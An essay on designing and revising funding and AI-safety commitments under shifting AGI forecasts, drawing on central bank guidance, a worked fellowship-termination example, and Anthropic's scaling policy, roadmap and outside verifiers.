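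The Reserve Bank tried amending its commitment in July 2021, when it decided not to extend its target to a later bond. This failed because the remaining commitment still had almost three years to run, long enough for the forecast to change again. Amending works best when the commitment's purpose still holds and only the terms are wrong, or when little of the commitment is left. If its premise has failed, repeated amendments mainly lead people to expect another. Boge and colleagues warn that a central bank that keeps revising the dates in its guidance can confuse people and lose credibility.

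Suspending a commitment looks attractive because AGI forecasts often reverse. It suits commitments whose beneficiaries can wait, such as a series of reports or an annual conference. The organization should say when the suspension will end and what will happen if the board has not decided by then whether to resume, because otherwise it has ended the commitment without saying so.

Suspension is a poor way to treat people who depend on a salary. A fellow whose pay stops for six months has to find another job, so she loses about as much as if the fellowship had ended. She may lose more if the funder tells her the fellowship could resume, because she will hesitate to accept a permanent position elsewhere. A funder should either keep paying while it decides or end the fellowship.

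### Changing a commitment quietly

Managers have some good reasons to change a commitment without announcing it. An announcement can alarm staff and donors, and critics sometimes punish an open reversal more than a quiet reinterpretation. An organization has no duty to publicize a change to an internal plan that nobody outside relied on.

Whether to withdraw from a pledge openly or quietly depends largely on how likely people are to discover a quiet withdrawal. Suppose an open withdrawal would do an organization 20 units of harm. A quiet one would do 5 if nobody noticed and 50 if someone did, because people would then doubt everything else the organization had told them. The quiet withdrawal is worse if the chance of discovery is above one in three, since 5 + 45 × ⅓ = 20. The chance is usually much higher for a pledge that matters, because the people who rely on it will notice when the money,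 report or test doesn't arrive. Anyone can also compare two published versions of a policy. Bond investors took only about a day to draw their conclusion about the Reserve Bank.

People also keep acting on the commitment until they learn of the change. If a funder decides in January not to renew a grant but doesn't tell the researcher, and she turns down a job in March because she is counting on the grant, the funder owes her more than if it had told her in January.

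These arguments may make quiet change look more dangerous than it is, since outsiders only hear about the cases that are discovered. Some organizations have presumably dropped pledges without anyone noticing and without consequences. But a pledge that can disappear unnoticed was probably doing little for anyone, so withdrawing it openly would have done the organization little harm too.

### A fellowship that ends after one year

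Suppose a nonprofit promised ten fellows $60,000 a year for three years, starting in January 2026. A foundation gave it $1.8 million for the fellowships, and a university hired a coordinator to look after the fellows. In December 2026, after a revised forecast shortens the expected timeline, the nonprofit decides to end the program and spend the remaining $1.2 million on testing AI systems.

The nonprofit should first ask the fellows whether they would like to move to the new project at the same salary. Suppose four agree. The nonprofit then keeps its promise to pay them for three years and changes only their work.

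The other six each expected another $120,000. If their pay stopped at once, a typical fellow might spend six months finding a job at $50,000 a year and earn $75,000 over the two years, which is $45,000 less. If the nonprofit pays her for six more months while she looks, she earns $30,000 from the fellowship and $75,000 from the job, so her loss falls to $15,000. The nonprofit should give her the six months' notice and a further $15,000. This costs $45,000, the same as full compensation for stopping at once, but the nonprofit also gets six more months of her work. Some fellows will have lost more, for example by moving to another country, so it should ask each of them what they would lose.

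The foundation gave its money for fellowships, so the nonprofit needs the foundation's agreement before spending any of it on severance or testing. The nonprofit should offer to return whatever the foundation does not want to redirect. It owes the university early notice and the $30,000 the coordinator will earn before her contract ends in August. It should also tell anyone preparing to apply for the next class.

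These payments come to $300,000, which leaves $900,000 for the new project. A dollar spent on testing therefore has to do at least a third more good than a dollar spent on the fellowship, not counting whatever the six fellows produce before they leave. If the board compared the two plans as though it could move the whole $1.2 million, it should redo the comparison before announcing anything.

The nonprofit should speak to the foundation first, because it needs permission, and then to the fellows and the university on the same day. Only after that should it publish a notice, which might read:

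> We will end our research fellowship on June 30, 2027, eighteen months earlier than we promised. In January 2026 we saw a 15% chance that AI would do most of a junior researcher's work by the end of 2028. We now see a 60% chance, and we no longer expect our fellows to have several years to use their training, as we had assumed. We were also influenced by wanting to spend the money on testing AI systems. Our income has not fallen. Ten fellows turned down other work because of our promise. Four will join the testing project and keep their salaries until December 2028. The other six will receive full pay until June 30 and at least $15,000 more. We will pay the university's coordinator until her contract ends. Our funder has agreed to these payments and to the new use of its grant. We will publish our first test results by September 30, 2027. We will not restart this fellowship if our forecast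 changes again, so fellows can safely accept other jobs.

The nonprofit can use the 15% figure to explain the payments, because it took on this risk when it asked the fellows to rely on its promise. It may still be tempted to leave the figure out, because it shows that the board knew of the risk at the time.

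## How to write a commitment that survives a new forecast

The Reserve Bank of Australia got into trouble partly because people remembered the year 2024 and forgot the conditions attached to it. When an organization makes a new commitment, such as an evaluator's promise to publish a standard test for dangerous AI agents, it can tie the commitment to a date, an observable condition, or a forecast.

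| Tied to | Example | Effect of a shorter forecast | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | By June 30, 2028 | The promise stays the same, but the test may come too late to be useful | It goes out of date, and nobody has a duty to notice |
| An observed condition | Before any company lets AI agents run research unsupervised | The promise stays the same, but the work is probably due sooner | People disagree about whether the condition holds, or it arrives before anyone is ready |
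| A forecast | Within six months of the median date for AC coming within two years | The evaluator may have to start at once | People disagree about whose forecast counts, and the next one may reverse it |

Anyone can check a date, so dates suit promises that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as salaries and regular reports. Forecasts are much harder to use because forecasters can disagree. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AC was 15 months away and Lifland's was 41 months away, so the evaluator in the last row would have had to start work under one forecast but not the other.

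### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England wanted to assure households and firms that borrowing would stay cheap, but without naming a date. Its main interest rate was 0.5% and unemployment was 7.8%. Its rate-setting committee announced that it would not consider an increase until unemployment fell to 7%. The guidance would lapse if the committee expected inflation of 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, if the public stopped expecting inflation to stay under control, or if a separate committee judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability.

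One strength of this condition was that the national statistics office measured unemployment, so the Bank could not adjust the figure. But the Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%, and many people treated those three years as the length of the promise. Unemployment fell to 6.9% in about six months. The Bank had assumed that the economy would have largely recovered by the time unemployment reached 7%, but it had not. Firms were hiring quickly while wages and output per worker hardly grew.

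In February 2014, with the published unemployment rate at 7.1%, the Bank replaced the guidance with a version based on the economy's spare capacity, which it estimated at 1–1.5% of GDP. It had not broken its word, since it had said that reaching 7% would not automatically lead to an increase in interest rates, and it did not raise them until November 2017. But the new guidance relied on a figure that economists have to estimate and often dispute, instead of one that anyone could look up.

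A commitment tied to a condition doesn't depend on a date, but it still depends on a belief about what the condition means. An AI company might promise stronger security once a model scores 80% on some benchmark, because it believes only a dangerous model could score that high. If developers then train their models for that benchmark, a harmless model may reach 80% years early. The company should write down what the score is supposed to indicate, so that people can tell later whether it still does. It should also publish a range of dates for when it expects a model to reach the threshold, or readers will settle on a single date themselves.

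### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky argued for conditional commitments in AI safety in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP. In one of his examples, a company promises that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users will have no easy way to get that help. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the model. Someone who expects such a model in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can support the same promise. Someone who thinks it will never exist should expect the promise to require little more than testing.

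The forecast still matters, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and a company starts work when its models come within 10 points of a dangerous level on a capability index. At 15 points a year, the rate for Anthropic's models before October 2025, the company has eight months. At the more recent rate of 29 points a year, it has about four, so it must pause for about two months or reach the dangerous level without the safeguard. The company can avoid this by defining its margin in months and converting it into points at the current rate, so that a six-month margin at 29 points a year becomes 14.5 points.

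Margins like this are hard to measure. The first version of Anthropic's RSP included a sixfold buffer in scale between the tests and the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer and that it had relied on rough estimates.

Tests can also fail to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company could no longer use those tests to rule out that the models had crossed its threshold for automated research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that they had not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey did not adequately support this conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic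 wrote in February that ruling out the threshold was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Anthropic had already partly solved this problem. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. People can disagree about whether a model is "clearly more capable", but that is much easier to judge than whether it can replace a researcher.

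A commitment should also specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Requiring the company to act as though a model has crossed the threshold until it can show otherwise gives it a reason to develop better tests, while letting it carry on as before gives it a reason to keep them vague.

An organization may also rewrite a promise before its condition is met. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. That revision was public, but someone relying on the original promise had little reason to look for it. An organization that revises a policy should list the promises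 it is dropping as well as those it is adding.

### When a forecast is the trigger

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, typically one likely to succeed within two years. The promise would have been hard to apply, and OpenAI has since left it out of its principles. In November 2026, OpenAI would have had to decide whether Anthropic was safety-conscious and value-aligned, whether it was ahead, and whether it would probably build AGI by November 2028. Many forecasters would by then have said that some company would probably build AGI by that date. But OpenAI would have judged all these questions itself, and answering yes to each would have meant giving up its main business.

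A more usable version would have named the forecasters and defined AGI. It would also have asked for a less drastic step first, such as opening talks with the other project, and delayed the larger step until people could observe that the other project was ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its trigger more exactly, with two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling,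 and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that one year brings two normal years of AI progress. In its example, AI's effective scale, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, so a year at twice the rate multiplies it by 81. Version 3.0 of the policy could also be read as requiring only that AI double researchers' productivity, which Anthropic corrected in version 3.1. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that AI has to speed researchers up about tenfold to double the pace of progress.

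The company had a good reason to include expectations. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research is finished, and on November 2 Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to recognize an acceleration in time. Eight days later, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it told them it had met the threshold based on what it expected. Zinner points out that it did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic's forecasts of its future models' performance were also among the evidence that METR could not publish. Anthropic therefore makes the forecast and decides whether it meets the threshold, and the public cannot check either step.

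Observed progress is easier to check, but it may not settle a close case. Zinner reports that METR used figures in Anthropic's private risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. The 0.03 gap between METR's figure and the threshold is far smaller than the error in measuring the pace of AI progress.

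An expectation is still a sensible trigger for precautions, because a false alarm does little harm. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research and publish its findings. These measures would be useful even if progress were slower than expected. But a forecast should only be able to make a safety pledge stricter, because otherwise a company could release itself from the pledge by changing its own forecast.

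Anthropic's policy also leaves it unclear whether one of its duties has begun. The company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic has declared the threshold met for the company and not for its newest model, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2.

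### Public goals and a record of changes

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives dates for goals that the company does not promise to meet. For most goals, the company states how confident it is of meeting them. It also reports what happened and keeps the original wording of finished and altered goals in *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two by April 2 |
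| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
| Plan for working on isolated networks | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Counted as complete on July 8 |
| Check that Claude's training and behavior match its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired on October 19 |
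| Outperform outsiders at finding ways around safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic made one of the changes partly because of a forecast. Ten days before the plan for isolated networks was due, it postponed the deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". If it had expected powerful AI later, the isolated networks might have kept their priority.

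The archive also shows partial failures. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped a routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Readers can compare this with the original goal and decide whether the reasons are good enough.

However, Anthropic grades its own work. For the last goal in the table, it compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. This is a strong result, but the original goal also covered chemical weapons, and Anthropic describes a comparison only for biological ones. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that public goals are not commitments and that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing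 models. Public goals work best alongside a few firm promises, such as the promise to publish the results.

The roadmap also shows that a fixed date can come too late. In October, Anthropic thought AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November, it declared that it had met its research threshold, seven weeks before the target date for its central records and automated investigations of attacks. A goal that has to be met before some event should have two deadlines, such as January 1 or one month after the company declares the threshold met, whichever comes first.

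### Review dates and expiry dates

A fixed review date means an organization does not have to reconsider its commitment after every new forecast, but cannot put off doing so forever. Anthropic set one for its work on customer data. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it had to publish a new goal or announce that it would not. After five weeks, it announced that it would not. If it had done nothing, everyone could have seen that it had missed the deadline.

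An expiry date differs from a review date because the commitment ends if nobody acts. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A company that may be tempted to abandon a safety pledge should therefore give it a review date but no expiry date. Expiry dates suit research programs and fellowships, which an organization should have to justify again before it admits more people.

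A forecast can help set the length of a program. Suppose a board will accept a probability *q* that AGI arrives before the program ends. If the median wait for AGI is *m* and the chance of arrival is the same each year, the longest acceptable term is

*n* = *m* × log₂[1 / (1 − *q*)]

With *q* at 20%, the longest term allowed is 0.32 times the median wait. A median of eight years allows a term of about two years and seven months, and a median of 15 months allows less than five months. Few people would leave a secure job for a five-month fellowship, so a funder with short timelines must either accept more risk or pay people more to take a short fellowship.

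### Verifiers with inside access

An outsider can check a condition inside a company only if the company lets them see the evidence. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They judge whether its redactions were reasonable, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who can elect most of the board, must approve the reviewers and can demand a review. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

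Reviewers who read a report every few months may miss what happens in between. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They will report incidents and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Amodei says this work has begun and wants frontier AI legislation to include embedded evaluators.

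Even when a verifier has access, the public may learn little, because the company may redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of METR's. A commitment can allow for this by asking the verifier only whether the condition holds and barring the company from redacting the answer. The public still has to trust the verifier, but not the company's summary of the findings.

A verifier can check when the company made its forecast, whether managers rely on the same dates when they buy chips and hire staff, and how accurate the company's past forecasts were, though it can't confirm when AGI will arrive. A small nonprofit can have another nonprofit do a simpler version of this check in an afternoon.

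### A model clause

Each form of commitment suits a different part of a program. In the following clause for a fellowship, new admissions depend on a forecast, promises already made depend on an observed condition, and the program ends on a set date.

> 1. Purpose: We will pay each fellow $60,000 a year for three years, so that they can learn AI safety research without looking for other work.
> 2. Assumptions: We assume that people will still do most junior research three years from now. In September 2026, we put the chance that AI will do most of it by then at 35%.
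> 3. Trigger: Every March and September, three named forecasters will estimate this chance for three years ahead, and we will publish their estimates. If the median estimate is above 60% twice in a row, we will admit no new fellows until it falls below 40%.
> 4. Escape clause: We may end a fellowship early only if AI already does most of the work that the fellow is learning. We may not end one because of a forecast alone.
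> 5. Verifier: An outside institute with no stake in the answer will decide whether this condition is met, within 30 days of a request from us or any fellow. We will publish its answer in full.
> 6. Notice: If we end a fellowship early, we will give six months' notice at full pay and a further $15,000.
> 7. Expiry: We will admit our last fellows in January 2030 unless we renew the program.

Suppose the forecast shortens sharply and then lengthens again.

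| Date | Middle forecast | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 35% | Admits a class for January 2027 |
| March 2027 | 65% | Publishes the forecast and waits |
| September 2027 | 70% | Cancels the class of January 2028 |
| March 2028 | 45% | Keeps admissions closed |
| September 2028 | 35% | Admits a class for January 2029 |

The program loses one class, and potential applicants have had warning since March 2027. The first fellows keep their salaries throughout and have no reason to look for other jobs. If the funder had promised to run the program only until the forecast passed 60%, it would have dismissed the first fellows in March 2027. If it had promised a class every January whatever the forecast, it would have admitted people in 2028 who had a 70% chance of learning work that AI would soon do.

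A single threshold of 50% would have produced the same classes in this example. But if the forecast alternated between 45% and 55%, a single threshold would make the funder open and close admissions every six months. The clause's gap between 40% and 60% would keep them open.

The short forecast might also prove right. Suppose the institute finds in March 2028 that AI already does most junior research, and the funder gives notice at the end of the month. Each of the first fellows would otherwise have earned another $105,000 by the end of 2029. The funder instead pays each one $45,000 and can spend the remaining $60,000 elsewhere. It can do this without having predicted the date correctly, though its fellows may dispute what counts as "most".

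A new forecast should be able to make a safety pledge stricter, but never weaker than its original terms. An AI company that tests each model for 30 days could promise to test for 45 days whenever the middle forecast has been above 60% twice in a row, and to return to 30 when it falls below 40%. With the forecasts in the table, it would test for 45 days from September 2027 to September 2028 and for 30 days the rest of the time. It could test a model for less than 30 days only if the verifier confirmed that the model differs little from one the company has already tested, and the company published that finding a month before release.
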